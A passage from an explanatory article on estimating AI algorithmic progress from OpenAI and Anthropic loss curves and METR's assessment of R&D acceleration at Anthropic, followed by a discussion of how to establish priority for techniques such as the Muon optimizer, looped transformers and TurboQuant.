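| A change of tokenizer | Losses in bits per byte |
| Newer models' training on more code | Losses on several kinds of recent text besides code |

The quarterly series would be the most informative. Someone at OpenAI could retrain small models with the recipe from each date, using the same compute budget each time to remove physical compute from the comparison, and evaluate them on the same test text. If efficiency rose steadily from 2023 to 2026, the steep fall came from applying old research late. If the rise sharpened in late 2025, the research itself got faster. Small models would not show gains that appear only at scale, so a few dates would need a full scaling ladder.

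### Steady capability scores

Neither of the two indexes METR examined, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's own Capability Index, has a break in early 2026, although a sharp improvement in base models should make the finished models more capable. In a research note of December 5, which Techkoll summarizes, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich propose that this is because models differ in how well they use a long output, such as a chain of reasoning, and progress in this skill raises benchmark scores while hardly changing the loss. Both indexes allow models to write at length, so their scores reflect this skill.

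On this account, OpenAI's gains came mainly from better use of long outputs until late 2025, and have come more from better base models since then. The overall rate of progress could then have stayed about the same while its source changed. The earlier comparison of GPT-4o with o3, which have almost the same loss but very different scores, is consistent with the first part of this explanation. The second part is less certain. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports, and the three researchers present the idea only as a possible explanation. Scoring each model under several fixed limits on output length would test the idea, because a better base model should help even when the model has to answer immediately.

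The lack of a break in the indexes is a reason not to treat the loss curve as a measure of overall progress, but it doesn't contradict the fall in loss. Even a 27-fold gain in pretraining could leave the indexes' trend unbroken if the gains from reinforcement learning slowed at the same time.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with the company's own loss curve. METR updated its post the same week. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than in OpenAI's data. METR suggests that part of the difference comes from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies measured loss on different text, so readers can't compare the levels or convert a fall on one curve into a fall on the other.

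The comparison somewhat supports gw's account of OpenAI. If a common cause such as AI-assisted research explained most of the change, the two curves should have bent in similar ways, whereas one company's failure to scale up would sharply bend only its own curve. This evidence is limited because the two laboratories could also have gained different amounts from AI.

Kaplan said more than Pachocki about the causes. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOPs. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. These views are consistent because finding better methods takes many experiments.

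An upper limit on a model's training compute sets a lower limit on the efficiency gain. Suppose a company's effective compute grew 27-fold between two models, and the earlier one used 3 × 10^25 FLOPs. If the later one used less than 10^26, physical compute grew by less than a factor of 3.3, so efficiency must have improved by more than a factor of 8. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this calculation for Claude yet. They would need the earlier model's compute and the values of E and γ for Anthropic's test text, and the limit of 10^26 FLOPs may not hold for the strongest Claude models. Kaplan is an insider and well placed to claim that algorithms dominated, but the claim can't be confirmed or contradicted from the curve alone.

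Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes two concerns from a follow-up post by Anthropic. Laboratories would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. The second concern resembles gw's backlog. A company held at a limit would keep improving its recipe in small experiments, and its loss could drop suddenly when the limit moved, even though its research had been steady.

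### What METR found inside Anthropic

A month before Anthropic published its curve, METR had estimated the company's rate of progress from private data. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at the company from August 12 to October 29. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models.

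METR worked with capability scores instead of loss. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| Estimate | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI | 1.9× (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |
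| METR's overall judgment | about 2×, with 1.3× or 3× no surprise |

METR suggests two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other models. METR also guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but considers the figure very uncertain. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

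METR's assessment addresses the question that OpenAI's curve leaves open, because METR saw figures for training compute. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If that is right, efficiency growth must have sped up by much more than the scores did. For example, suppose that physical compute had been growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grew twelvefold. If scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling their pace requires effective compute to grow 12², or 144-fold, a year. Physical compute still grows only fourfold, so efficiency has to grow 36-fold. Even a pace of 1.3 times the old one would require efficiency to grow 6.3-fold a year instead of threefold.

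"Efficiency" here includes everything except the amount of compute, so better reinforcement learning and training aimed at benchmarks both count. The calculation also assumes that a given growth in effective compute still adds the same number of points. If reinforcement learning made scores respond more strongly to compute, the required efficiency gain would be smaller.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't assess it for themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. It says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain about them, so the redactions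 probably don't conceal a decisive measurement.

The precise size of the speedup matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

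Even the public part of the data allows other readings. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a one-time jump at Mythos, the Claude model family above Opus, the previous top line. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the scores quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use Mythos, raises that multiple to 1.69. A jump could come from a single increase in model size, and it would mean continuing progress had sped up by less than METR's 1.9. METR's statement about compute is evidence against a change in compute's growth rate, but dprkay is unsure whether it also rules out a jump. Hiring may have contributed too. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mention it, and another names a non-AI factor, which Anthropic redacted.

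### Reinforcement learning that arrived later

nostalgebraist, another LessWrong user, questions whether the speedup at Anthropic has anything to do with AI-assisted research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, points to an earlier break in the ECI. The frontier's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Broken down by company, that was a speedup at OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar at the time. Anthropic's own rate doubled only in late 2025. If AI had doubled the pace of research on top of the earlier change, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has had a single doubling. The natural conclusion is that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic about a year after it reached OpenAI.

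Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three measures, the best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models had a one-time jump and a slope two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had caused the change, though Epoch AI notes that it had only about a year of earlier data for the fourth measure.

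Loss curves provide a test of nostalgebraist's explanation, because reinforcement learning leaves pretraining loss almost unchanged. If reinforcement learning were the only cause, Anthropic's scores should have started rising faster while its loss stayed on the old trend. METR's reading that the loss also fell faster in 2026 is therefore evidence that reinforcement learning was not the only cause, although the change in slope is not very clear. Late reinforcement learning could still explain the rise in scores in late 2025, with better or larger pretraining runs adding to it the following year. Separating the two effects would require knowing how much compute Anthropic used for each stage of training for each model, and METR is the only outside group known to have seen the company's training-compute data.

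## Deciding who had a technique first

A full record of the experiments at OpenAI or Anthropic would show which changes lowered the loss, but not who thought of those changes first. Establishing who was first takes dated papers, code and correspondence. The answer affects who gets credit, as well as studies of where new techniques come from and how much compute it takes to invent them.

### What "first" can mean

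Veteran neural-network researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Yann LeCun clashed in 2026 over who deserves credit for JEPA, an architecture that LeCun proposed in 2022. Schmidhuber calls it "essentially identical" to a system that he and a co-author described in 1992. LeCun thinks ideas are easy to come up with and the real contribution is showing how to make them work. Both can be right, because Schmidhuber is claiming credit for the idea and LeCun for making it work.

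A claim to have been first can refer to at least five achievements:

| Achievement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Stating the idea | A dated description precise enough for someone else to implement |
| Making it work | Code or a finished run that does the job at an affordable cost |
| Measuring a gain | A comparison with a tuned baseline at equal compute |
| Showing it at scale | A large run, or a scaling ladder that reaches large budgets |
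| Explaining it | A theory that correctly predicts what happens when someone alters the technique |

To settle a claim:

1. Write down the mechanism as an equation or a few lines of code, without its name.
2. Search for that mechanism under older names and in neighboring fields.
3. Date each candidate by the first public version that contains it.
4. Compare the mechanisms, then separately compare what each was for.
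5. Look for contact between the groups, and decide whether the later work was derived, independent or concurrent.
6. Name the earliest known work for each of the five achievements, since a further search may find an older one.

The second step matters because names change. Looping, which means reusing the same layers, is also called recursive depth, recurrent depth or weight sharing across layers. Growing a model by copying its layers is called stacking, staged training or depth up-scaling. A search for the current name mostly finds papers written after that name caught on.

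### Dating the evidence

The year in a citation is often later than the year a technique first appeared. The journal paper on rotary position encoding (RoPE), the method that LeRoPE modifies, came out in February 2024, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) dates the technique to February 2021. The preprint site arXiv keeps every version of a paper with its date, so the relevant date is that of the earliest version containing the disputed idea, which may not be the first version.

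A code repository records a date for every change, but that date comes from the programmer's computer and is easy to alter. The date the hosting site received the change is better evidence. Patent applications usually stay secret for 18 months after filing, so an application can be published after a rival's paper and still have an earlier filing date.

Web pages need more care because their authors edit them. Keller Jordan's write-up of Muon is from 2024, but in July 2025 Jordan added the passage on Muon's earliest precursor. Anyone who dated the whole page to 2024 would wrongly conclude that Jordan had credited that work from the start.

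Once the dates are clear, the later work counts as derived if its authors used the earlier one, and independent if they didn't know of it. Two works are concurrent if they appeared too close together for either to have built on the other. Emails, citations and copied code are direct evidence of derivation, and shared arbitrary details can also be evidence. For example, Jordan found the constants in Muon's formula, such as 3.4445, by an ad hoc search, although the simpler 2, −1.5 and 0.5 would also have worked. Two groups working independently could easily arrive at the same equation, but they would be unlikely to arrive at the same five-digit constants.

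Conferences have their own rules about concurrent work. In 2025 NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, treated a paper as contemporaneous if it had appeared online after March 1, about two and a half months before the deadline. Reviewers were not supposed to reject a submission based on a comparison with such a paper. Authors were still expected to cite and discuss contemporaneous work, and anything that had influenced them counted as prior work whatever its date. ICLR, another main conference, used a window of four months. These windows change from year to year, and they govern what a reviewer may demand without establishing who had a technique first.

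### Posts, talks and private use

Ideas often appear in a forum post or a talk before anyone writes a paper. How much credit such a source deserves depends on whether a third party can confirm its date, how specific it was, and whether it predicted a measurable gain. A remark that optimizers should "normalize the updates" fits dozens of methods and deserves a mention at most. A post that gives the update rule and predicts a third fewer training steps can be tested, so it deserves real credit if it is right.

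Jordan announced Muon in a post on X on October 4, 2024. A web archive has a snapshot of the post, which defines the optimizer, and Muon set a record in the NanoGPT speedrun eleven days later. This evidence establishes priority as well as a paper would. Anil (2026), who had earlier worked on scaling up the Shampoo optimizer, announced on X in June 2026 that an optimizer exists that outperforms the whole Shampoo family, in which Anil includes Muon. The date is clear, but the post doesn't give the update rule, so outsiders can't check the claim. If someone else publishes a better optimizer next year, the post will be evidence that Anil knew of an improvement, but not that it was the same one.

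Unpublished use inside a laboratory is even harder to credit. Outsiders can't compare the laboratory's mechanism with the published one, and employees who say they had a technique years ago may be remembering something broader than the method they have just read about. Their employer also has a motive to claim credit once a rival has published.

The best evidence is a record that the company could not have altered later, such as a patent filing. A company can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the text of an internal report. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but if the company later releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed when the hash was published. An outside auditor with access to the code history could also vouch for a date. Released weights can prove that a model had a certain architecture by its release,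 but they reveal much less about its optimizer or data.

Even solid proof that a company used a technique privately would not explain anyone else's gains, unless employees who changed jobs took the idea with them.

### The ancestry of Muon

Stripped of its name, Muon's step is UVᵀ, which is the averaged gradient UΣVᵀ with all its strengths made equal.

The earliest known precursor is stochastic spectral descent, which Carlson and colleagues proposed in 2015. They orthogonalized the gradient in the same way, then multiplied the result by the sum of the strengths. They used the method on restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of neural network, and the same year combined the idea with an adaptive optimizer for ordinary feedforward networks. They did not average over steps, and they computed the factors with standard or randomized matrix decompositions.

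Shampoo, published by Gupta and colleagues in 2018, reached nearly the same step by another route. It keeps running sums of GGᵀ and GᵀG, where G is the gradient matrix, and multiplies G on each side by the inverse fourth root of one of them. If the sums contain only the current gradient, the step is

(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) × G × (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = UVᵀ

Each outer factor multiplies a direction of strength s by s^(−1/2), so a strength of 4 becomes 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, and a strength of 0.25 becomes 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1. Bernstein and Newhouse pointed out this equivalence in 2024 and recommended a fast way to compute the result, the Newton–Schulz iteration, whose mathematics dates back to about 1970.

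Tuddenham and colleagues came closest in 2022. They orthogonalized each gradient and then averaged the results, whereas Muon averages first. The order can reverse the direction of an update. For a matrix with a single entry, orthogonalizing keeps only the sign. If three successive gradients are 5, −1 and −1, weighted equally, the 2022 method averages +1, −1 and −1 to get −0.33. Muon averages the gradients to get 1, and keeps the positive sign. In the best setup Tuddenham and colleagues tested, well-tuned gradient descent with momentum beat their method. Jordan suggests this may be why nobody had cited the paper in connection with Muon.

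Jordan's group made the idea practical for language models. The iteration in some versions of Shampoo needs 32-bit arithmetic, while Newton–Schulz is stable in 16 bits. In their code repository, *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) claim more than 30 percent extra sample efficiency for less than 3 percent extra running time.

Jordan acknowledges that Muon was partly derived from earlier work. Bernstein and Newhouse sent Jordan their paper, and Bernstein had been posting about a closely related method for months before Muon existed. Carlson and colleagues seem to have been independent precursors, since the only documented path to Muon is through Bernstein and Newhouse. Within the project, Bernstein and Jiacheng You independently found the same way to save arithmetic in the Newton–Schulz step at about the same time.

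Given a single gradient, Muon and Shampoo take the same step, so Anil's description of Muon as Shampoo renamed is fair in that case. Over multiple gradients they differ, because Muon averages the gradients while Shampoo sums their products. Muon's step also takes less computation.

Who first measured Muon's gain against a tuned baseline depends on what counts as tuning. Jordan reports tuning both optimizers on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which reached GPT-2 XL's score on a commonsense test in 10 hours with Muon and 13.3 with AdamW. Jordan also argues that the speedrun guarantees a good baseline, because anyone who could make AdamW equally good could have set a record by switching back to it, and seven researchers had set twelve further records without doing so. This is a good argument for the speedrun's small model, but it weakens over time because later contestants tuned everything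 else around Muon. The more thorough re-tests came in 2025, and their estimates of the gain still differ. Moonshot has the best public claim to have shown that Muon works at scale, first with Moonlight and then with Kimi K2.

### Looped and growing transformers

Chen and colleagues combined two older lines of work. One began with the Universal Transformer of 2019, which applied a shared block of layers repeatedly. Chen and colleagues used the same layout as Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model from 2025 that looped only its middle layers and ran its opening and closing blocks once each.

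The other line of work, growth, uses a small model's trained weights to start training a larger one. Net2Net did this in 2015, and Shen and colleagues used it to train transformer language models in stages in 2022. In 2024 Du and colleagues compared several ways to enlarge a model and found that copying its trained blocks worked best, with a 50 percent speedup.

Chen and colleagues took this growth step from earlier researchers, who mostly wanted to reuse the compute already spent on a smaller model. They used it to build a model that stays shallow while it learns simple patterns and becomes deep when more depth is needed. Their boundary operator is also mostly inherited. Earlier looped models already fed the opening block's output in again between passes, and Chen and colleagues also do this before the closing block. But none of the earlier growth studies they cite had reported a change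 in the scaling exponent.

They also credit an informal source with partly inspiring the project. In June 2026, Neel Gupta submitted code for a recursive language model to slowrun, a language-modeling contest run by Q Labs, where some of them work.

The concurrent paper they cite is *SMELT* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and two other organizations. It is dated August 10 and appeared on arXiv in September, the same month as theirs. SMELT is a mixture-of-experts transformer that runs the middle half of its layers twice. To offset the second pass, the researchers made the model narrower, then added experts to restore its total size. They also adjusted the attention heads so that the memory for stored keys and values hardly changed. SMELT used 6.8 to 18.0 percent less training compute than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, a multiplier of 1.07 to 1.22 that rose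 with scale.

Both groups found an architecture whose advantage over an ordinary transformer increases with compute, but their techniques differ, so neither has priority over the other. SMELT reuses the same weights on both passes and never grows, while Chen and colleagues got their largest gain from growth with separate weights.

*SMELT* claims to be the first study of block-level looping that covers several scales, matches all three budgets (compute per token, total parameters and key-value memory) and fits a separate scaling law to each architecture. Each condition excludes another paper. LoopMoE matched compute and parameters at two sizes, but not key-value memory. DREAMER matched compute, parameters and memory, but it repeats a single layer 16 to 32 times instead of a block. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) had fitted scaling laws to looped mixture-of-experts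 models by May, but those models stored fewer parameters than the ordinary ones.

With that handicap, the May paper got a different result. Looped mixture-of-experts models scaled better than ordinary dense transformers but worse than mixture-of-experts models without looping. A month earlier, Schwethelm and colleagues had found that running a block r times in a dense model was equivalent to having r^0.46 separate blocks. Two passes were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 blocks, and looping performed worse at equal compute. Who first showed that looping helps depends on which baseline it is compared with.

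In September, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) at Meta published *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, which claims the first scaling law to model recurrence and sparsity jointly, along with model size and data. This is compatible with the claim in *SMELT*, because *SMELT* fits a separate law to each architecture instead of putting the loops into one formula. The publication of so many similar papers within a few months suggests that the idea followed naturally from work everyone had read, and a lead of a few weeks is weak evidence of who contributed more.

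### TurboQuant and RaBitQ

An open dispute from 2026 concerns two methods of compressing vectors, the lists of numbers that AI systems store and compare. Vector compression can save memory when a finished model runs, but it doesn't reduce training compute. The dispute still raises the same questions about credit.

Gao, first author of the older method, RaBitQ, says in *TurboQuant and RaBitQ* that Google's TurboQuant paper has serious problems in how it describes RaBitQ and compares the two methods, both in theory and in experiments. Gao says the RaBitQ team raised these problems by email before the paper went to ICLR, which accepted it in January 2026. Critics also say the experiments ran RaBitQ on a single processor core and TurboQuant on an Nvidia A100, a fast AI chip.

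According to Machine Heart's *TurboQuant's Alleged Misconduct*, TurboQuant's second author, Majid Daliri, replied publicly that TurboQuant does not build on RaBitQ and that the random rotation it applies to vectors is a standard method older than RaBitQ.

The published timeline rules out concurrent discovery. RaBitQ's papers and code came out between May and September 2024, and TurboQuant's paper followed in April 2025. Daliri reportedly asked the RaBitQ team for help reproducing their method in January 2025, so at least one of TurboQuant's inventors knew of it. That doesn't prove that TurboQuant was derived from RaBitQ, because both teams could have taken the rotation from older work. Daliri's reply reasonably counters the claim that RaBitQ invented random rotation, but it doesn't address the complaint about the experiments. Running a rival method on slow hardware is another way of comparing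 against a poorly tuned baseline. Testing both methods on the same chip would settle that complaint.

### Tracing the techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started from Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were based on, and listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers used and cited. For each innovation, Barnett went back to the original paper and, where it gave enough detail, added up the compute used to train all the models in it.

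The original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs, on a single machine with eight chips. A method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once used the most compute of the 36 innovations, nearly 10,000 times as much as the transformer paper. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, although some of those needed thousands of chips to test. Barnett calculates that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2.

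Some techniques have separate entries for their invention and later confirmation. Fill-in-the-middle training, in which the model learns to supply missing text between two passages, has one entry for the paper that introduced it in July 2022 and another for DeepSeek's validation in June 2024. The validation used about a third more compute than the original paper.

The method is a sensible way to find what went into a model, but it relies on the developers' own citations. Developers tend to cite their colleagues, and DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3. Barnett also counts only the paper that introduced or validated a technique, not the work behind it. The same search applied to Kimi K2 would probably stop at Jordan and never reach Carlson. The method also misses failed experiments and closed laboratories' unpublished work.

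### Credit and cause

Documents can establish who had a technique first, but finding out whether it caused a gain requires an experiment that compares training with and without it. If a historian found a complete description of the Muon optimizer in a 1995 paper, Jordan would lose his claim to having the idea first, but Muon's compute multiplier would stay the same.

The feature a technique shares with its ancestors may not be the one that causes the gain. Carlson, Tuddenham and Jordan all made the gradient equally strong in every direction, and the ancestry above follows that step. *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) reports that random or inverted strengths work just as well. *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* measured how evenly several optimizers treat the different directions. Muon brings the strengths almost exactly to 1, while SOAP leaves a spread of about 2 to 3 and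 Adam one of about 12, but this evenness does not fully explain how well the optimizers perform. If these results hold up, the idea that Carlson and colleagues had first is not the main reason Muon works.

The same distinction applies to the 2022 method of Tuddenham and colleagues. Jordan reports that averaging before orthogonalizing works better than the reverse order, which they used, but measuring how much of Muon's gain comes from that change would take two well-tuned runs that differ only in the order. If both orders did equally well, the 2022 method lacked only a faster computation and a better test. If Muon's order did better, the reordering caused part of the gain, and Jordan would deserve credit for that part.
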